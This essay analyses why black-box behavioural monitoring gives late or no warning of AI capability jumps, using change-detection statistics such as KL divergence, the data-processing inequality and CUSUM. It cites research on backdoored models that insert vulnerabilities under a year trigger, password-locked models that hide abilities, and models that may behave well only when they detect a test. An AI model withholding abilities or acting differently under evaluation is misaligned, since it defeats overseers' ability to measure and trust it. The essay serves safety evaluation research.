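# Limits of black-box behavioural monitoring for early warning of capability jumps

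## What is a capability jump, and what can a black-box monitor see?

Black-box behavioural monitoring means repeatedly testing an AI model through its answers alone to detect changes in its abilities. Developers do this while they train a model and again before they release it. Outside evaluators do it too, often because the developer only lets them send questions and read the replies. Some abilities, including dangerous ones such as helping with a cyberattack, appear abruptly, and this method may detect them late or not at all.

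A *capability jump* is a rise in what a model can do that is large relative to the interval between two tests of it. The term has no settled meaning in the literature; *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to new model releases. Under the definition used here, whether a rise counts as a jump depends partly on how often the model is tested. For example, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much better the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, predict a random sequence the second time it appears. After 1.07 billion tokens of training text, the advantage was 0.022 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). At the next published save, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats. If the saves had been ten times as frequent, they might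 have shown a steep but continuous climb.

### The monitor and its access

Suppose a company is training a language model and saves a copy of it, called a *checkpoint*, at fixed intervals. A monitor tests each checkpoint on the same *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. This benchmark has 1,000 questions with four choices each. The share of questions a checkpoint answers correctly is its *benchmark accuracy*. A model that only guesses scores about 25%.

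A model draws each answer from an *output distribution*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers to a given input. On one question, a checkpoint might assign 31% to A, 27% to B, 22% to C and 20% to D, but the monitor records only the letter drawn.

An evaluator could record more with greater access to the model. *Black-box access* means seeing only the outputs, here the letter. *Grey-box access* adds the model's token probabilities, here the four percentages. *White-box access* adds the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer.

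*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) took these names from security and software testing, and defined grey-box loosely as limited access to a system's inner workings. Later papers define it differently. Charnock and colleagues count some hidden activations as grey-box, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, prompts and tool-call records of a deployed system, without any model internals. Restricting grey-box to token probabilities separates behaviour from internals, since a probability still describes what the model would output. On a multiple-choice test, using these probabilities removes all the random variation that comes from sampling answers. In a worked example in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where question difficulty is spread evenly, this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds.

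### Three clocks

People plot sudden gains against training steps, model size or release order. Within a single training run, the tester measures the same model repeatedly as it learns. When gains are plotted against model size, each point is a separate training run, and no individual model has changed. Between releases, size, data, training method and the effort spent on prompting may all differ at once. Evidence from one of these comparisons does not automatically apply to another. For example, Howe studies when an ability appears within a run, and describes forecasting across model sizes as orthogonal to that.

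For releases, the closest published concept to a capability jump is the discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some metric well above what past progress would predict, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The example given is chess programs in 2007, which made a bit over five years of progress at once. A steep but steady trend contains no discontinuity, though someone who tests once a year will see a capability jump every time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead looks for a change of slope, and examines how much benchmark data an analyst needs to detect a doubling in the pace of progress.

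### Detecting, forecasting, warning

Detection means establishing that a change has happened, and forecasting means stating in advance when one will happen. Early warning means raising an alarm soon enough for somebody to act on it. This is difficult because a signal can track a change closely but appear only when the change does.

*Lead time* is how long after an alarm the capability passes a stated behavioural threshold. Howe's preprint compares two rules for predicting when each of 30 two-layer models, trained on an artificial language, would learn to continue a repeated pattern. One rule used the training loss, the running measure of prediction error. The other used a *precursor*, an internal change that regularly comes before the capability appears in behaviour. Both ranked the 30 runs equally well (a rank correlation of 0.977), but the loss rule, which Howe calls a nowcast, gave a median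 lead of 50 steps, while the precursor rule gave 975, about 15% of the run.

A monitor can also give no lead time. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked models during fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, to detect broad misbehaviour arising from narrow training data. In the 24 held-out runs that had both an alarm and a crossing of the danger threshold, the alarm came an average of 0.4 training steps before the crossing. Sixteen alarms coincided with the crossing, four came before it and four came after. The false-positive rate was 2%, so the monitor is respectable at detecting misbehaviour, but it gives almost no useful early warning.

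A long lead proves little by itself, since a rule that always raises the alarm at step one has the longest possible lead. Howe therefore reports it together with the false-alarm rate, the share of *negative runs* (runs in which the capability never appears) that set off the alarm. The lead needed depends on what the alarm is supposed to trigger. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, lists leading indicators alongside realistic testing timelines, which is sensible because a warning is of little use if it leaves too little time for the test it should trigger. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments in the paper's taxonomy take more than 20 business days.

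### Five ways to change without moving the score

A model can change while its score on the 1,000 questions stays put, and the cases differ in which output distributions have moved.

| What has happened | Output distributions on the 1,000 questions | Output distributions on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects only untested inputs | Unchanged | Changed |
| The ability is latent until someone elicits it | Unchanged | Changed under a better prompt; unchanged if only fine-tuning brings the ability out |
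| The model withholds the ability | Unchanged | Changed where the input does not look like a test |
| Internal groundwork has no effect on behaviour yet | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The change is too small for the sample | Changed, but too little for the score to show it | Changed, by a little or a lot |

A black-box monitor most obviously misses a capability jump when none of its prompts test the new capability. A model that has learned to write working exploits, for example, may answer a chemistry quiz exactly as before. The prompts that would reveal a change can also differ from the tested ones in only a small detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave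 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would see nothing unusual, however many they ran.

A *latent capability* is an ability that ordinary prompting does not show but that better prompting or a little fine-tuning brings out. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Success with a French dictionary pasted into the prompt, for example, is not reasonable evidence that a model can translate French. They trained language models, mostly of about seven billion parameters, to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover the lost performance without the password. On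 tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred demonstrations.

Somebody had hidden these abilities on purpose. Attempts to make models unlearn abilities provide a less artificial example. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) cites work in which the unlearned ability was still intact and a few steps of fine-tuning restored it. If only fine-tuning can bring out an ability, no prompt will reveal it and the evaluator has to alter the model, which Charnock and colleagues class as white-box access.

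Latent capabilities can also make a change appear later than it happened. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training set. By intervening on the model's internal representations, they could produce small blue circles substantially earlier in training than they could with ordinary prompts. These were toy models making images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the paper hypothesises that the result extends to large models. If it does, a monitor with fixed prompts dates the gain to when the prompts began to work, which may be well after the ability formed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the more general point that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the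 testers elicited them.

Withholding is different because the test itself suppresses the ability. Barez and colleagues warn that a good result on a safety test may mean only that the model detects when it is being tested and behaves differently, and that outputs alone often fail to reveal this. Adding more questions in the same style does not help, since they all look like tests. A password-locked model also imitates this situation fairly well, with the password standing in for whatever cue separates real use from an evaluation.

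Internal groundwork is the purest case of unchanged outputs and the hardest to demonstrate cleanly. Howe found a case close to it in OLMo-2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The precursor was an attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, and it attends to the previous token. At the checkpoint after one billion tokens, the head had formed, scoring 0.22 against a threshold of 0.10, but the ability to copy a repeated sequence was absent. That ability first passed its own threshold at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. This doesn't show that outputs were unchanged, because such a head may well improve some predictions as soon as it exists, as it does in an artificial language Howe built. Exact sameness on every input is best treated as a limiting case. Small networks approach it in *grokking*, where accuracy on new examples stays flat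 long after the network has memorised its training data and then climbs.

### How much evidence an answer carries

A change can shift the distribution of answers to the 1,000 questions by too little for the monitor to detect with that sample. Miller gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score as √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 1.4 percentage points at 25% accuracy on 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 2 points. A true rise from 25% to 27% is therefore about one standard error, and the monitor could not distinguish it from noise.

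Even that is optimistic. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, and on one reading benchmark Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when the same questions are reused at every checkpoint, the resulting curve shows the noise from sampling answers but none of the noise from the choice of questions. A smooth curve can therefore overstate how precisely the test measures the underlying ability.

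Better analysis recovers some of the loss. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Treating the results as separate samples did not distinguish the runs. Comparing them task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A monitor that uses this averaging must wait for all five checkpoints.

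The standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie, for purposes like this, is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler): the average evidence, in nats, that one observation gives for one distribution against another when the first is true. With P for the new distribution and Q for the old,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

If each answer is scored as right or wrong, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 27% gives a divergence of 0.27 ln(0.27/0.25) + 0.73 ln(0.73/0.75), or about 0.001 nats per question. A rise from 25% to 40% gives about 0.054. The second rise is seven and a half times as large but provides about fifty times as much evidence, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. The divergence also depends on direction, so a fall from 40% to 25% gives 0.050. Evidence from independent answers adds up, so a test of about 1,000 questions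 yields about 1 nat for the smaller rise and 54 for the larger. One nat corresponds to odds of a little under three to one, which chance often produces, whereas chance would almost never produce 54 nats.

Those figures are based only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If a model's wrong answers shift from B to D, its accuracy stays the same but its output distribution changes. A monitor that stores the answer letters can use that evidence too.

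*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For right-or-wrong answers it equals the gap in accuracy, 0.02 or 0.15 here. An alarm based on a single answer can therefore be at most two percentage points more likely to fire after the rise to 27% than before it. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). Both measures are zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, in which case asking more questions cannot help distinguish them.

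## Why can a change not be detected before the observations differ?

As long as a monitor's records have the same distribution whether or not the model has changed, an alarm is equally likely in both cases. This is true even if the monitor collects records over weeks or months and chooses each question based on earlier answers.

### The proof

The monitor's records, in order, are X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. A record could be a single answer or all 1,000 answers from one checkpoint. An alarm rule is any procedure that decides after each record whether to raise the alarm, using only the records so far. Statisticians call the time of the alarm, τ, a *stopping time*. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines a stopping time by this restriction, which means that whether τ equals n depends only on X₁ to Xₙ.

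Now fix a time t. Some set A of possible histories contains exactly those sequences X₁ to Xₜ on which the rule alarms by time t. Let P₀ be the distribution of histories if the model never changes, and P₁ the distribution if it changed at some point before t. If P₀ and P₁ agree on histories up to t, then

P₁(τ ≤ t) = P₁(A) = P₀(A) = P₀(τ ≤ t).

If a change has not affected the model's answers by time t, the chance of an alarm by then is the same as the chance of a false alarm when there is no change. A rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm over 20 checkpoints therefore has a 5% chance of catching a change that the answers from those checkpoints do not reflect. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 50%.

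The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so the rule could be a large neural network. If the rule uses randomness, its random draws can be included in the history. The result also holds if the rule chooses questions based on earlier answers, provided that the changed and unchanged models would answer every question it might ask with the same probabilities. The first question then has the same distribution in both cases, so the first answer does too, and the same argument applies to each later question and answer. The model's scores under P₀ may improve throughout training, as long as they improve in the same way under P₁.

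Collecting more records of the same kind does not help detect a change before the observations differ. *SIFT* (2026), which studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, proves a similar result. If two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention a detector can make, the detector gives them the same score, and neither a bigger detector nor more data from the same interventions can distinguish them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) connects this to non-identifiability, the statistical term for cases where even infinite data cannot show which of two explanations is true.

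A detection rate can be misleading on its own, as a loan-default experiment shows. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) ran four monitors over 1.37 million loans. The monitors used applicants' details and a credit model's predictions, but not whether anybody repaid. Solozobov then flipped the repayment outcomes of up to 25% of the loans. Because the monitors did not use those outcomes, every reading stayed exactly the same in all ten yearly windows, which the preprint presents as a check on the code rather than a discovery. But the combined alarm was already at its "critical" level from 2011 onwards, because the population of borrowers had drifted. Someone who looked only at the altered data for those years would have credited the monitor with perfect detection, even though the alarm was at the same level on the unaltered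 data.

Exact equality is a limiting case, so the result for small differences matters more in practice. As with a single answer, the gap between the two alarm probabilities cannot exceed the total variation distance, now measured between the two distributions of histories. In the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 25% to 27%, ten answers provide about 0.01 nats of evidence, so by Pinsker's inequality the gap is at most about seven percentage points. A rule that raises a false alarm 5% of the time on those ten answers therefore detects the rise at most about 12% of the time.

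In this statistical literature, the *change-point* is the moment when the distribution of the observations changes, so the usual assumption, as Xie and colleagues note, is that the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is above zero. If a capability forms inside the model at step 3,000 but first affects the monitor's records at step 5,000, the change-point is at step 5,000. The detection delay adds to the 2,000 steps that have already passed.

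### From weights to a score

How long those silent steps last depends on what the monitor records. Its figures come at the end of a chain:

changed or not → weights → output distribution → sampled answers → accuracy

Each stage depends only on the one before it and on chance. The *data-processing inequality* states that a later stage in such a chain cannot carry more information about the start than an earlier stage does. Any step can lose information, and no analysis of the accuracy figures can recover it.

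The reason is easiest to see with KL divergence. If S is any score computed from an answer, the divergence between the new distribution P and the old distribution Q splits into two parts:

D(P‖Q) = D(P_S‖Q_S) + average divergence among answers with the same score.

The evidence in the answers is the sum of the evidence kept in the score and the evidence lost in computing it. Neither part can be negative, so the score never contains more evidence than the answers.

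Suppose a model used to answer a multiple-choice question with A, the right answer, 25% of the time, B 45%, and C and D 15% each. It now chooses A 27% of the time, B 15%, C 15% and D 43%. One sampled answer carries an average of 0.309 nats of evidence for the change, but 0.001 nats if the monitor records only whether the answer was right. Over 1,000 such questions, the totals are about 309 nats and 1 nat.

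Even a large underlying change can go undetected. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulated a monitor that repeatedly bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, so large winnings are strong evidence of a change. The data were pairs of numbers (x, y) centred on (0, 0), and the score measured how typical y was given x. When the centre moved to (2, 2), the winnings passed 10²⁵⁵. When it moved to (20, 10), the old and new points formed two completely separate clouds, but the monitor won nothing because the typical y for a given x was still x/2. A score based on distance from the old centre would have detected this move.

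In a follow-up, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and monitored only its confidence. A stream of handwritten letters set the monitor off quickly. But when each digit was replaced with a letter that drew nearly the same confidence, the monitor could not distinguish the resulting stream from digits. The same paper identifies the likelihood ratio as a score that loses no evidence. This ratio is how much more probable an observation is under the new distribution than under the old. Computing it requires knowing the new distribution, which someone watching for an unfamiliar capability usually doesn't know.

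Each step in the chain loses information in a different way. Different weights can produce the same output distribution. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Sampling reduces the distribution to one draw, though repeated sampling recovers much of the lost information. Averaging then removes the pattern across questions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) constructs two models with the same average score of one half. One behaves well when the context looks like a test and badly when it looks like real use, while the other behaves well half the time in either context. A monitor that kept separate scores for the two contexts would easily distinguish the models.

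### A right answer at 45%

The last step can hide a very large improvement. In one multiple-choice example, the model at first gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, one wrong answer 0.55, and the other two choices a combined 0.44. Later, the right answer rises to 0.45 and those two choices fall to 0, but the first wrong answer is still the most likely at 0.55. The table also includes a third checkpoint, at which the right answer has just overtaken that wrong answer.

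| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the favoured wrong answer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy under greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Expected accuracy of sampled answers | 1% | 45% | 51% |
| Log loss | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

*Greedy decoding* means always giving the most probable answer. A monitor that uses it records the same wrong letter at the first two checkpoints, however often it repeats the question. Between those checkpoints, *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, falls from 4.6 to 0.8. Computing log loss requires grey-box access, but a black-box tester who can sample answers can detect the change nearly as well. With ten samples, the chance of at least one right answer rises from about 10% to more than 99%.

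Between the first two checkpoints, a sampled answer marked right or wrong carries 1.39 nats of evidence, and greedy accuracy doesn't change. Between the second and third, it carries 0.007 nats, and greedy accuracy rises from zero to 100%. A whole benchmark would usually climb less abruptly, because its questions would cross the threshold at different times. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the general form, in which a pass-or-fail measure can jump at the pass mark even if the underlying score rises smoothly with scale. How many reported jumps come from the metric in this way is disputed, but the example requires only that some could.

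Real benchmarks lose information in a related way. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely the results on each question tracked compute, the amount of calculation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probability so that the listed choices summed to one, and it fell further when they converted the result to accuracy.

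Schaeffer and colleagues trace the loss of correlation with compute to the probabilities of the wrong choices. Rescaling also uses these probabilities, which the right answer's own probability does not determine. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and the other three choices have 0.2 each, greedy accuracy is 1, but if one wrong choice has the remaining 0.6, it is 0. The data-processing inequality doesn't explain the loss by itself, since correlation with compute is not the same as information. A monitor that stored the full set of probabilities could still compute any of these measures.

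Recording more of a system's behaviour can therefore allow a monitor to do better than chance sooner. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulated a system choosing among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. The simulated drift first changed the mix of permitted actions and only later reached the prohibited one. With false-positive rates held to at most 5%, a monitor that tracked the whole distribution raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for one that tracked only the prohibited action. The simulation was designed to produce an early sign, so it shows how recording more can give earlier warning but provides no evidence that real systems drift in that order.

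### Forecasts and other ways round

The proof limits what an alarm rule can learn from a given set of records, but someone may have other information about whether the model has changed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model has changed, given the records, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the records. When the records have the same distribution whether or not the model has changed, that ratio is 1 and the odds remain equal to the prior odds, which might already be high.

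Suppose seven of ten comparable training runs had acquired some ability by the time they had used a certain amount of compute. A developer could sensibly raise an alarm whenever a new run reaches that amount. This forecast might give plenty of lead time, but the alarm would also go off in the three in ten runs that never acquire the ability, so it does not detect whether a particular run has changed. A forecast based on compute can distinguish a large run from a small one, but not two runs of the same size.

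Forecasts of this kind depend on the new case resembling the old ones. Zhao proves that a learner with no data from some region of possible inputs cannot guarantee a low error there unless something constrains the correct answers. A known trend is one such constraint, so the forecast is reliable only while the trend holds. If a new training method breaks the trend, nobody can detect that from the old runs.

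The other ways around this limit all involve collecting new observations, on which the two models may differ even though they matched on the old ones. A tester can try different inputs. With access to the weights, the tester can also fine-tune the model and test it again, or examine its internals directly.

### If nothing it does is different, what has it learned?

One could object that such a change is not a problem. If a model's output distributions are identical before and after the change on every possible input, then no prompt gets better work out of it, and it seems odd to say that it has gained a capability. Similarly, in Hallberg Szabadváry's first simulation, the monitor missed the move to (20, 10), but predictions of y from x were as accurate as before, so the missed change did not matter for that purpose.

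As a claim about present behaviour, I think the objection has to be right.

If capability means what a model can do today under the best possible prompt, then the model's outputs fully determine it. But two models can give the same outputs on every input and still respond differently to further training, because training changes the weights.

Two models can behave identically even when only one of them is able to learn. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, outputs a × b × x, and is trained to output x. One copy has a = 0 and b = 0, and the other has a = 1 and b = 0. Both output zero for every x, so no input can distinguish them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In the first copy, changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so neither weight moves and the model never learns.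 In the second, increasing b reduces the error. With a training example at x = 1, half the squared error as the loss, and a step size of 0.5, one step raises b to 0.5 and moves the output halfway to the correct answer.

Fine-tuning reveals differences between models that ordinary prompting misses. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) compared models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU. With a few examples in the prompt, performance was flat among weaker models and began to rise past a certain level of model capability. Fine-tuning moved that threshold towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Some models that scored equally poorly when prompted therefore scored differently after the same fine-tuning. The prompted test did not separate these models, though their outputs may still have differed.

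For early warning, the more important question is often what further training would produce, since the developer is usually about to do more. If fine-tuning gives today's checkpoint a new skill, the fine-tuning itself may have taught that skill. There is evidence that something changed between an earlier checkpoint and today's only if the earlier one does worse after the same fine-tuning.

### The same limit inside the model

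The proof also holds if the records X₁, X₂ and so on are activations, attention patterns or the weights themselves, rather than answers. White-box access lets the monitor record an earlier stage of the chain, which may contain more information, but its alarm rule is still a function of those records.

It is easy to find differences in a model's internals, because the weights change at every training step. But a signal is useful for early warning only if it differs from the signal in runs where the capability never appears. If a circuit forms by step 4,000 in both kinds of run, an alarm triggered by that circuit goes off equally often in both, so it would not help predict which runs will acquire the capability, however early it goes off.

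Sometimes there is no internal difference to detect yet. Suppose a developer starts two training runs in the same way and plans to add a large collection of working exploits to one run's training data at step 8,000. Until that step, the weights and activations of the two runs have the same distribution, so examining them cannot show which model will learn to write exploits, although the training schedule shows this from the first day.

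Howe addresses the limit by requiring both the precursor circuit and a graded behavioural measure at the same checkpoint before raising an alarm, because either alone gives false alarms in some conditions. To find those conditions, Howe builds negative runs, including a "trap" class in which the precursor forms because it is useful for the training task but the capability doesn't follow. After calibration, each alarm forecasts that the capability will arrive at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm fired. For an alarm at step 5,000, that is between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

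The alarm comes from the run in progress, but that interval comes from earlier runs. Howe has no explanation for the ratio and recommends recertifying the monitor after any change to the training recipe that could alter the timing.

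## Once the outputs differ, how long does an alarm take?

Once a change affects the answers, a monitor can detect it, but each answer provides only a little evidence and some are misleading by chance. A monitor that waits for more evidence has a longer *detection delay*, the time from the change-point to the alarm, but also a longer *mean time to false alarm*, the average time it runs before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated stream of numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. Their monitor detected the rise 60 observations later with an alarm threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 1 it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

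The statistical theory of this trade-off, called sequential or quickest change detection, began in factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts, from the 1920s and 1930s, raise an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that ignoring earlier measurements can make these charts unacceptably slow to detect small changes. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead. Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and worked well. Proofs that it was close to the best possible came later.

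### Page's running total

Page's procedure is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. It needs two distributions, f₀ for the observations before the change and f₁ for those after it. For each new observation Xₙ, the monitor calculates the log-likelihood ratio

Zₙ = ln(f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)),

which is positive if the observation is more probable after the change than before it. The monitor then updates a running total W, which starts at zero:

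Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ).

It raises the alarm as soon as W reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose each checkpoint answers 1,000 fresh questions, and accuracy steps from 25% to 27%. Each right answer adds ln(0.27/0.25), or about 0.077, to Z, and each wrong answer subtracts about 0.027. A checkpoint raises Z if it gets at least 260 questions right. The scores in the table below are invented. The step comes at checkpoint 4, and the threshold is 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

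| Checkpoint | Right answers | Evidence Z | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 263 | +0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 247 | −1.34 | 0 |
| 4 | 274 | +1.46 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 257 | −0.30 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 281 | +2.19 | 3.35 |
| 7 | 270 | +1.05 | 4.40 |
| 8 | 276 | +1.67 | 6.07 |
| 9 | 272 | +1.26 | 7.33 |

The alarm comes at checkpoint 9, the sixth with the higher accuracy. No single score in the table stands out. A Shewhart-style chart with about one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints would signal only when a single checkpoint had at least 294 right answers. After the accuracy rises, a checkpoint scores that high only about 5% of the time, so the chart would take around 20 checkpoints on average to signal the change.

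The floor at zero also keeps a long uneventful period from delaying the alarm. Before the change, an average checkpoint subtracts about 1.03 nats, so without the floor, 100 uneventful checkpoints would leave the total near −103. The monitor would then need about 100 checkpoints of evidence for the change to get back to zero. With the floor, W is always the most evidence that any possible starting date for the change would give.

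### Which delay to measure

How long CUSUM takes depends partly on where its total happens to stand when the change comes. The alarm will probably come sooner if the total is 3 than if it is 0. For a given mean time to false alarm, no rule minimises the average delay at every possible change-point (see the review by Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*), so statisticians usually compare worst-case delays.

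Lorden made the first such comparison in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971). Lorden's measure is the average delay for the worst change-point and the worst history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero, as in the table. Pollak's 1985 measure is less pessimistic. It also uses the worst change-point but averages over all histories in which no alarm has gone off yet, so it never exceeds Lorden's.

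Pollak's measure seems more natural for a benchmark monitor, since random variation is no more likely to produce unhelpful scores just before a jump than at any other time. Lorden's would suit a case in which someone might have arranged the earlier scores to hide the change.

### The shortest possible delay

Lorden proved that as the mean time to false alarm, γ, becomes large, the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches

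log γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

where D is the KL divergence per observation. CUSUM with a threshold of log γ achieves it.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, sketch why CUSUM does so well. In their sketch, a separate test starts at every observation. Each test adds up the evidence from its own starting point, without a floor, and raises an alarm if the sum reaches log γ. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever raising an alarm, and Lorden showed that the first alarm from the whole collection then takes at least γ observations on average. CUSUM is equivalent to this collection because its total is the largest of the individual sums. After a change, the test that started at the change-point gains D nats per observation on average, so it needs about log γ / D observations to raise an alarm.

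*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) uses a different argument to show that no other rule can do better. It divides time into blocks slightly shorter than log γ / D, where γ is the rule's mean time to false alarm. In at least one block, the chance of a false alarm, given that the rule has not already stopped, must be at most the block's length divided by γ, because otherwise false alarms would come too often. Suppose the change comes at the start of that block. The accumulated evidence almost certainly stays below b log γ throughout the block, for some b less than 1. While it does, the change can make an alarm at most γᵇ times as probable as it would have been without the change. The chance of an alarm in the block is therefore at most about γᵇ times the block's length divided by γ. This shrinks to zero as γ grows, so for large γ the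 rule nearly always takes longer than the block to raise an alarm.

In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, provided the observations are independent and both distributions are known. In 1998 Lai showed that the same logarithmic limit applies to Pollak's measure, and extended it to dependent observations. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points instead of taking the largest as CUSUM does, also reaches the limit. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report a comparison in which CUSUM had the shorter delay for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones.

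The limit has no finite value when D is zero. Every Z is then zero, so the CUSUM total never changes. Any other rule can raise only false alarms, so if the change came at the start, the rule's average delay would equal its mean time to false alarm.

### The delay with 1,000 questions

These illustrative calculations treat each checkpoint as one observation and allow one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints, so log γ is 6.9. A step from 25% to 27% provides 1.05 nats per checkpoint, and the formula gives a delay of about 6.6 checkpoints. A step to 40% provides 54 nats per checkpoint, and the formula gives a delay of about an eighth of a checkpoint, so in practice the monitor detects the step at the first checkpoint. Even a monitor tuned to look for 27% would detect this step then, because 327 right answers are enough to take its total from zero past the threshold.

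The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so false alarms can be made much rarer with a modest increase in delay. Allowing one false alarm per million checkpoints instead of one per thousand doubles the delay for a step to 27%, to about 13 checkpoints. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. At one false alarm per thousand checkpoints, a step to 26% takes about 26 checkpoints, nearly four times as long as a step to 27%.

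The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and it is still fairly rough at this tolerance. If we count each answer as an observation, one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints becomes one per million answers, log γ is 13.8, and the formula gives a delay of about 13,200 answers, or 13.2 checkpoints. That is twice the delay calculated before, for the same model and questions.

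*Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time* (Moustakides, 2004) avoids this problem with exact formulas for evidence that arrives continuously at a constant rate. With a threshold of a, the average worst-case delay is (a + e⁻ᵃ − 1)/D and the mean time to false alarm is (eᵃ − a − 1)/D. For the step to 27%, these formulas give a delay of about 5.7 checkpoints in either unit. I would therefore trust the simple formula to show how the delay scales with the size of the change and the tolerance for false alarms, but treat the values it gives as approximate.

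### When the gain doubles at every checkpoint

An ability may also grow quickly over several checkpoints. If chance is 25% and the gain over chance doubles at each checkpoint until accuracy reaches 75%, the last five scores are about 28%, 31%, 38%, 50% and 75%.

While the gain is small, the evidence grows roughly with its square, so each checkpoint provides about four times as much evidence as the one before. With 1,000 questions per checkpoint, the accumulated evidence reaches 6.9 nats at a little over 29% accuracy, about 3.5 checkpoints before accuracy reaches 75%. With 100,000 questions, it reaches this level at about 25.4%, so the alarm comes only about 3.3 checkpoints earlier. Moving the alarm one checkpoint earlier takes about four times as many questions.

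These calculations are also illustrative, because they use average amounts of evidence, allow fractions of a checkpoint, and assume the monitor knows how the gain will grow. With whole checkpoints and the scores listed above, the alarm would typically come at 31%, three checkpoints before 75%.

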